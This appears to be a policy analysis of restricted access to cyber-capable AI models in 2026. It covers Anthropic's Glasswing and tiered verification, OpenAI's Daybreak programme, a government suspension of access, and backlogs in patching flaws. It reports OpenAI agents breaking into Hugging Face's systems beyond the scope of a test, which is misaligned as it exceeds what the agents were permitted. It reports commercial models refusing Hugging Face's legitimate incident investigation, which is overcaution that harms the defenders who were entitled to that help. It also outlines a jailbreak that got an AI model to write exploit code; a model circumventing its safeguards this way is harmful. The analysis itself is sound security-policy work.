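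Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups joined Anthropic in spending thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company expected that someone eventually would, so it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse. It accepted that some customers would object.

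Withholding had also become less useful because of a rival's progress. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had tested nearly as well as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic did not give this as its reason.

The defenders' head start could survive the release, because Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 for work that Fable 5 blocked. But their advantage now depended on whether Fable 5's safeguards held, which was disputed within three days.

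### The export directive of June 2026

On June 12, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order, which the article calls unprecedented.

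The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least powerful.

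The government had some reason to worry, because Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities and only its safeguards made it fit for public use. Nobody can tell from one small bypass what a larger one might allow. Still, the evidence Anthropic published favors the company, because an attacker gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into work that freely available models will do. The order was also badly matched to the problem, because a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners.

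On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn them promptly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

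Defenders immediately lost the strongest model available to them. The first US organizations waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to other partners in the US and abroad. Eighteen days is about a tenth of a six-month head start. Defenders could use other models in the meantime, so they lost less than a tenth of the head start's value. Anthropic doesn't report how many repairs the shutdown delayed.

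The change to the safeguards may have hurt defenders more. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but conceded that it would flag more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work. Organizations in Glasswing could avoid the problem by using Mythos 5, which programmers outside the project could not use to check their code.

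Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process, but it objected that this order followed no such process. The company has begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. But the scale would be voluntary, and a government could still act on its own judgment.

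The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. A developer can plan a head start for its partners but does not fully control when it begins or ends, so a defender who builds a repair program around a single restricted model could suddenly lose access to that model.

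### OpenAI's principle and its Critical rating

OpenAI took a different approach with its April 2026 program, moving from limiting what models can do toward checking who is using them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted to use objective criteria, such as verified identity, and to automate the checks over time. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

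In November OpenAI gave its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of approved customers. This was consistent with its April statement, which made an exception for models trained to be more permissive about security work, saying they would need "more restrictive deployments". OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April, to vetted companies and researchers.

What was new in November was the model's rating. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that it first published in 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the Critical level for cybersecurity by two conditions, either of which is enough:

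- The model can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

The first model OpenAI rated Critical was GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose flagship. In expert-led tests, Astra combined unknown flaws in a hardened browser so that opening a single web page let it run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had delayed the model in August, when it could not rule out Critical capability. Days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had rated High, the level below Critical.

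A Critical rating requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it does not determine who gets the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on September 3 that the company was releasing Astra broadly. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden security requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and classifiers add another layer of protection. GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical, but OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public gets a guarded version and chosen defenders get a less guarded one.

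The safeguards must also cover the risk that a model goes beyond its instructions, which vetting customers cannot remove. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* accordingly stresses that the company trained the new model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

GPT-6 Cyber's results explain the caution about releasing it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same supporting software. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) adds that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, and that the exploits could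 let an attacker with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it.

OpenAI said it would extend the model over the following weeks to every customer in Daybreak Red, the tier for advanced work such as simulated attacks. The restriction therefore fits most of what the company said in April, but it fits the promise of objective criteria less well, since someone at OpenAI still had to choose which approved customers went first.

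### The case for each approach

The case for tight restriction is strongest where a few companies can protect many people. If Apple or Microsoft repairs its operating system, hundreds of millions of users benefit without using the model themselves. Restricting access to a small group also leaves fewer accounts for thieves to steal and for the developer to monitor. Restriction is also easier to reverse than open release. Anthropic could widen access in June after restricting it in April, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them.

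Broad verified access does more for the many organizations that write their own software or run unusual systems, whose flaws no large vendor will look for. General-purpose models often refuse their requests, because a request to test one's own server looks much like a request to attack someone else's. Axios found that by August many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. Verifying defenders' identities can prevent those refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders everywhere need frontier models before attackers use them at scale. Companies that wait for a perfect vetting system may give defenders access too late.

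Open, cheap tools can reach people who would never apply to an access program. A volunteer maintainer can run one on every code change, which is useful because new code keeps introducing flaws. According to Shao, Google at first emphasized a lightweight, low-cost model for scanning large codebases repeatedly. Such a tool doesn't have to match frontier models to be useful, since the weaker models in *HoF-Bench* could still find many of the easier flaws.

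Older security software provides a precedent for wider access to AI. The security company SpecterOps makes BloodHound, a free tool that maps the chains of permissions an intruder could follow through a company's network (SpecterOps, 2026). It grew out of an earlier tool, PowerView. Once defenders could see the routes intruders used, they could decide where to block those routes. SpecterOps has an interest in defending tools it built, but it accepts that wider access to advanced models also requires authorization and safeguards.

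A developer can also keep the model and give maintainers its findings and proposed fixes, which avoids giving the public an unguarded model. By April, OpenAI's free security scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its Codex Security tool had contributed to fixing over 3,000 serious vulnerabilities. For small projects, this seems better than requiring maintainers to apply for access or publishing the model's weights, provided the findings are accurate enough to be worth a volunteer's time.

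Companies have begun to combine the approaches. By November, Google also had a program called Fairwind, which offered vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without security guardrails.

### Objections and replies

Restricting a model, whether tightly or through identity checks, lets a private company decide who gets access and what counts as legitimate defense. The company could turn away a competitor or a researcher who has criticized it. OpenAI responds to this concern by relying on published, objective criteria. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and business, might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues for a larger government role, because developers design their programs without the classified intelligence that would show them which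 threats matter most.

Each reply has a weakness. The company would still write and apply any objective criteria. The government has better information, but in June it cut off vetted defenders along with the public and gave few reasons. An independent body would do most to answer the objection, but Anthropic was still running its own verification program when it expanded the program in October.

Defenders outside the programs may also fall behind. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restriction is practical but points out that large companies depend on open-source projects that have no security budget. Their maintainers receive reports generated by other people's AI tools, without necessarily having the tools themselves. Developers reply that the benefits reach downstream users, and IAPS recommends choosing software suppliers and security providers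 for early access for this reason. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and invited maintainers to apply for access. A supplier can fix a flaw in a shared product for everyone who uses it, but this does not help a hospital that has set up its own network badly.

Another complaint is that restricting a model also helps market it, because buyers may find a model more appealing if it is described as too dangerous to sell freely. Developers do have a commercial motive. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of 2026, and the company had hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Shao cites a Gartner forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Ee and Kraprayoon concede that managed access makes developers' claims harder to verify, and cite Mythos as an example.

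But a danger can be real even if a company profits from it. Outside tests confirmed that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. GPT-6 Cyber found new flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla classified 81 of them as high severity and began releasing fixes. The best safeguard against exaggeration is to let outsiders test a model before the sales campaign begins.

The simplest objection to open release is that attackers get the model too. Many capable models, including open-weight ones, will soon be widely available anyway, as OpenAI noted when it launched its trusted-access pilot. That answers the objection for capabilities that attackers already have, but withholding a model that is well ahead would still delay them by several months.

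### Matching conditions to approaches

The table applies the framework to the conditions that developers faced in 2026. A developer may face several at once and need more than one approach, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together.

| Condition | Approach | Example | When to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can already get an equal capability | Promote access: release openly and subsidize use | Low-cost code scanners | A new version goes well beyond what attackers have |
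| The model is well ahead at building exploits, and its safeguards are unproven | Deny by default, except for makers of widely used software | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Safeguards survive outside testing, or rivals catch up |
| The model is well ahead, and its safeguards have survived outside testing | Release it to the public with blocks, and give verified defenders a version with fewer | Fable 5 and Mythos 5; GPT-6 Astra | Someone finds a jailbreak that adds to what attackers can do with other tools |
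| The developer has trained a very capable model to refuse less | Manage access: start with a few approved users and widen in stages | GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Monitoring shows misuse, or the first stage passes without it |
| Even a vetted user's account would be too dangerous if stolen | Deny by default, and test other organizations' systems for them | The attack-testing service that IAPS proposed | Defenders have closed the weaknesses that the tests reveal |
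| The defenders at greatest risk lack the staff to use a model | Promote finished tools and pay for people to install them | The UPGRADE program for hospitals | The organizations can run and supervise the tools themselves |

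## Choosing and vetting the defenders who get access

A company that restricts a model has to pick its first users from a very large pool. In June 2026, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced security tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of that group.

### Whom Glasswing admitted first

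The eleven launch partners in April were all American, and ten were large companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The other was the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. Anthropic sent $2.5 million of its $4 million in donations through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security programs, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and the other $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

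The usage credits were worth up to $100 million, 25 times as much as the donations. Credits pay for a model to search code and draft patches, whereas donations can pay people to check the reports and release the fixes. After the preview period, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to Mythos Preview and $125 per million tokens of output.

The roughly 150 organizations Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries. Some were in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had been scarce in the first group. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

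Anthropic chose organizations whose code an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organizations rely on. But this criterion doesn't measure how much a defender needs help. Apple could pay to search its own code, while a town's water utility serves far too few people to qualify.

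Many open-source maintainers were also still waiting for access. Anthropic named maintainers of critical projects as a priority for later expansions, along with more infrastructure providers and safety testers. Willison welcomed the project when it began but noted the bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners", who would not get the model.

In August the company began serving some of these people without vetting each one for direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting a user steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of suggested patches cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning product for large customers, and began adding it to other companies' security tools. It also offered $35 million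 in credits to organizations that help open-source projects. Restricting access this way lowers the risk but does not remove it, because an attacker who could get a copy of widely used open-source code scanned would gain a valuable list of its flaws.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The expanded Cyber Verification Program absorbed Glasswing in October 2026. The program had previously given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The higher tiers cover penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with the owner's permission, and red teams, which play the attacker for an organization.

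| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, exploit development | Authorized attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
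| People allowed | No default limit for an organization | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

According to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, one owner or administrator applies for the whole organization and gives its legal name, address and business registration number. The applicant shows government-issued photo identification, may have to take a live selfie, and then describes the security work. Defense Access requires little else, so the check mostly confirms applicants' identity and does little to test their skill or honesty.

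Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work, and the evidence needed depends on the kind of applicant. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, such as a public registry or a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Applicants must also secure their own accounts, because anyone who steals an approved account can do everything its owner could. Organizations seeking Defense Access must attest that users sign in with a second proof of identity besides a password. They must also replace API keys, the codes that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they will need phishing-resistant sign-in, which a fake login page cannot capture, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant sign-in, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network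 traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic relies on the organization's word for much of this, but its software checks some settings and keeps a workspace inactive until those settings meet the rules.

Limiting how many people at each organization have access also limits how many accounts a thief could target. In the two higher tiers, an organization can add only members of the team named in its application. Every administrator of its developer account counts toward the limit, and an organization that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Even so, if about 200 Glasswing members each filled 25 places, 5,000 people would have access to the least restricted version of the model.

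Anthropic also requires members to let it keep their data. Organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally without data retention. An exemption protects secrets such as unpatched flaws but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if an exempt account is stolen.

An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting for a decision on a higher one, and anyone turned down can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

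The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, so a foreign grid operator that wants the fewest restrictions has to satisfy a government other than its own. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) confirms the government's role and reports that existing Glasswing members will move into the tier. This move fits the tier's stated purpose loosely, since many members joined to search their own code, which does not require attacking a power grid.

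Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval covers only work on an organization's own systems, plus independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service.

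### OpenAI's path to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI began with broader access. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it offered reduced blocking to users who verified their identity and kept an invitation-only level for researchers who needed more access. It also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws.

The first 17 organizations OpenAI named, listed in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were less varied than that suggests. Eight are banks or investment firms, five had also been Glasswing launch partners, and none is a hospital or a utility. The credits spread the benefit somewhat further, since the first recipients included Semgrep and Socket, which check the open-source components that other companies use in their products.

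In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks. According to OpenAI figures quoted in The Stack, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together, for an ordinary user and 2.0% for a Blue member. The specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, completed 95.0%. These figures show that a defender who needs to build exploits gains almost nothing from Blue over ordinary access. They are weak evidence of how often Blue refuses proper defensive requests, because Blue is not meant for the kind of work they cover.

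Blue members also have to wait before they get fewer refusals on the newest models. OpenAI currently applies the same standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue members as for the public. Red members get fewer refusals on Astra and can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic is more generous, since even an individual with Defense Access can use its latest Mythos model with reduced blocking.

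OpenAI is stricter about how individuals sign in. They must own a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity. A passkey stored in software does not count. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to comply. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Reduced refusals are off until an administrator enables them, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must switch them on for each request. This switch protects against careless use more than theft, because a thief who controls the account can also use it.

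Applicants can more easily predict whether Anthropic will accept them than whether OpenAI will, because Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts. Those lists favor applicants who already have the right certificates. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the planned use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favor a well-known company over an equally careful unknown one.

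### Three applicants

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small file-compression program, and a stranger reports a flaw in it. The volunteer can apply to Anthropic as an individual, but only for Defense Access. They need a paid plan and photo identification, and should hear back within two days. Once approved, they can use Mythos to confirm the flaw and check a patch, though Mythos costs extra on Anthropic's Pro plan. Approval covers only one person, so a fellow maintainer has to apply separately. Developing new exploits falls under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals.

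The same volunteer could apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue after buying a hardware key. But a maintainer with little free time may be better off applying to neither program. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) offered open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. The volunteer then doesn't have to learn to direct a model, though somebody still has to review the findings.

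A four-person penetration-testing firm has a harder time. It needs Red Team Access, and Anthropic accepts any one of several proofs in the firm's own name. One is a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, and another is a recognized testing accreditation. Without any of these, the firm needs all of the following:

- business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
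- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months

A firm founded eight months ago by two excellent testers would fail the age requirement, but one recent CVE credit would make it eligible. A recent credit would also make a two-year-old firm with only one certified tester eligible. These rules make it harder to set up a fake company to get access, but they also make access somewhat harder for honest newcomers.

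Once approved, the firm needs further permission to use the model on a client's systems as a managed service. Anthropic aims to decide on this in about a week. The firm's staff must then operate the model themselves and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. OpenAI also lets members test systems they do not own if the owner has explicitly authorized it, but forbids them to pass their access on to customers.

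The third applicant is a power-grid operator's in-house test team. It starts with Red Team Access because it attacks its own systems. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most critical infrastructure operators. Running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access, even though power grids are one of Anthropic's examples. To prove that it has a security program, the team can submit an international security certificate or evidence of the security rules its sector must follow. It also names its leader, gives its approximate size, supplies its listing in the sector's registry and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It shows its skill through certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

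To move up, the team has to describe work it cannot do with Red Team Access, such as an authorized attack test on the equipment that controls substations. The US government then joins the review, which has no deadline. The ban on physical damage still applies, so the team would have to show that an attack could reach a circuit breaker without using it to harm anything. If the operator hires outside testers, the testers' firm should apply.

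Another option for an operator without a test team is Anthropic's new Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies on-site engineers along with models. For a small utility, that support is probably more useful than a higher access tier.

### When legitimate defenders are blocked

Even an ordinary question can trigger a block. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Graham Helton (2026) recounts asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request as a security violation and directed Helton to the verification form. One such block is a minor inconvenience for a researcher, but the same mistake matters more during an attack.

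Hugging Face ran into that problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The company, which did not yet know whose agents they were, wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. This required giving the models the attack commands and exploits. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

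The rejected models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports from Hugging Face's later and longer account that they "refused a large part of that work". Forlini also dates the attack to July 9 through July 13.

Hugging Face's account is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct an urgent investigation, but it does not show that they made the break-in worse. The intruder got in through weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets, and the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the attack. The company does not report how long the refusals delayed its investigation, and it says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

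Verification might have prevented some of the refusals. Anthropic's program already covered Opus models in July, and incident response and malware analysis now fall under Defense Access. But Hugging Face does not say whether it had applied, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked on permitted work. Applying during an attack would be a poor plan even with a two-day review, because this attack lasted about four days.

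Another reason to use GLM-5.2 was that it kept stolen credentials and attack data on Hugging Face's own machines, whereas Anthropic's program normally requires Anthropic to retain users' data. A defender who needs that privacy should have an open-weight model ready before an incident, as Hugging Face recommends. Such a model gives the defender no head start, but it ensures that the investigator's tool is no more likely to refuse requests than the intruder's.

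Vetting also did not protect defenders' access when the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security and technology industries. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized the letter. He feared the suspension would set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

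### When access reaches the wrong people

The clearest documented leak began on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems. About two weeks after the launch, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously, though apparently not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

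The weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so better vetting of Glasswing's members would not have stopped this. A developer has to check the contractors who can reach the model as well as its customers, and to find out quickly when somebody unexpected is using it. Two weeks is a long time in a head start that may last six months. The group apparently did no harm, but an intelligence agency could have used that time to collect unpatched flaws.

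Evidence that a hostile state obtained access is much weaker. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the June order to officials' unconfirmed suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company about the order.

### Signs that a program operator can watch

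Vetting happens at the start, but a thief can take over an honest member's account months later. The rules that members agree to help an operator notice, because they define what normal use looks like. Several departures deserve attention:

- Someone signs in from an unfamiliar device or network. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts programs' requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.
- More people use the account than the application named, or an account approved for internal work starts handling customers' requests.
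- The targets change. A maintainer's account that has only ever examined one project starts asking about a bank's login page.
- Requests shift from testing a weakness to hiding from the system's owner or staying inside it. OpenAI continues to block help with stealth, stealing credentials and deploying malware for verified defenders, so repeated attempts are a warning even when they fail.
- The model receives requests that no approved member can account for. In the April leak, this might have been the most useful sign.

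None of these signs proves misuse, since engineers travel and penetration testers get a new target with every contract. A member's security team can settle many doubtful cases by confirming that a test was authorized, which is one reason to ask for the names of the team's leaders in advance.

Even a good detector of stolen accounts would flag more legitimate accounts than stolen ones. Suppose thieves control 10 of a program's 10,000 accounts. A detector that catches 90% of the stolen accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 9 stolen accounts and about 100 legitimate ones. If the operator automatically shut off every flagged account, about eleven defenders would lose access for each thief stopped, some of them perhaps while responding to an attack. Human review makes more sense for all but the most dangerous requests, but reviewers need some record of what the account was doing.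 That need is the best argument for data retention, and it is why members exempted from retention should monitor their own accounts more closely.

Outsiders can supply warnings too. Quartz reports that Anthropic planned a program for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws.

An operator should watch for wrongful refusals just as closely. It can measure how often its safeguards block approved users from work their tier allows, and how long applicants wait. The delays in Red Team reviews are one sign of this problem, and testers who have to wait may turn to an open-weight model that no operator monitors.

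## Getting discovered software flaws fixed and the fixes installed

After a model finds a flaw, people still have to complete many steps before anyone is safer. In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch them. Its figures for open-source software support this. By November 2, its models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, and maintainers had released patches for 629.

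### From a model's report to an installed patch

| Stage | Who does it | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | The finder, or a security firm it hires | Skilled people have to run the code and weed out false alarms |
| Rate its severity | The security firm, then the maintainer | A good rating requires knowing how people really use the software |
| Remove duplicates | The finder, then the maintainer | Other people's reports of the same flaw are often still private |
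| Report it | The finder | Maintainers can handle only so many reports at once |
| Write a patch | The maintainer, sometimes from the finder's draft | Few people know the code well, and many are volunteers |
| Test it | The maintainer and companies that build on the code | One change can break many products |
| Release it | The maintainer, then the makers of products that contain the code | Release schedules |
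| Install it | Whoever runs the affected system | Owners fear breaking a working system, or don't know they have the code |

In Glasswing's open-source work, six outside security firms do most of the checking. They reproduce each suspected flaw and rate its severity again. Once they confirm a flaw, they or Anthropic look for an existing fix and write a detailed report.

The maintainers then repeat much of this work. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data transfer tool curl, describes his team's routine. At the time, seven experienced maintainers were handling three or four security reports a week. One usually replied within an hour. Several then spent a few hours to a few days checking whether the claim was right, and they dismissed most reports. For the few valid ones, they agreed on a severity with the person who reported the flaw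 and drafted a first patch together.

A serious flaw can also force a project to change its release schedule. In October 2026, curl's maintainers released a version a few weeks early because of a high-severity flaw, only the third of that severity they had announced since 2021. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the same version fixed 21 lesser flaws and that the team would keep the details of the serious one secret until release day.

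Installation is the hardest stage to observe. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects, and warns there that a released patch may not be widely installed. The Glasswing figures therefore show how many flaws maintainers have patched, but not how many users have installed the patches.

### What happened to Glasswing's findings

Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 22, 2026. The scans produced 23,019 candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws counted before anyone checks them. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. The outside firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were valid and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. If the same share of the unchecked ones deserved that rating, the 6,202 would include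 nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Anthropic reported 175 of the 530 with only the model's own rating, so those are not among the 1,752 that reviewers had checked. The 75 patches are about 1% of all 6,202 flaws, but that figure understates how quickly maintainers fix flaws because it includes ones they had not been told about.

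A message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's first totals for flaws of every severity. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, equal to 6% of the flaws reported. It had sent 1,129 of the reports without checking them first.

Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about data that showed so many findings and so few fixes. Anthropic had said that most reports were still well within the 90 days its policy allowed for a patch. It had also said that it was probably missing some fixes, because maintainers often patch a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to search for the change with Claude. But it accepted that the low number partly reflected a real problem, because its reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do.

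The 90-day explanation has since become much weaker. All 1,596 reports were more than 90 days old by late August, and in early September the dashboard showed 421 patches in total. Even if every patch fixed a flaw reported by May 22, maintainers would have dealt with only about a quarter of those reports. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates.

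| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Candidates not reported | 21,423 | 32,879 |

Between those dates, Anthropic's models added nearly 15,000 candidates while the number Anthropic had reported rose by about 3,500, so the number it had not reported grew by half. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, had warned about the backlog in June, estimating in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through the candidates it already had. Many of the unreported candidates will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, but Anthropic also hasn't had the capacity to report a large number of confirmed flaws.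 By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers through those firms.

The 37,966 candidate flaws led to 629 patches. In the four-fraction model of a head start, this makes the combined fraction for reporting and patching about 1.7%, compared with 30% in the illustrative starting case.

### Two counts of the same fixes

Anthropic publishes a second record, which it calls a ledger. For each finding, it posts a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't altered them. The ledger also lists the status of each finding, and it shows far fewer fixes than the dashboard.

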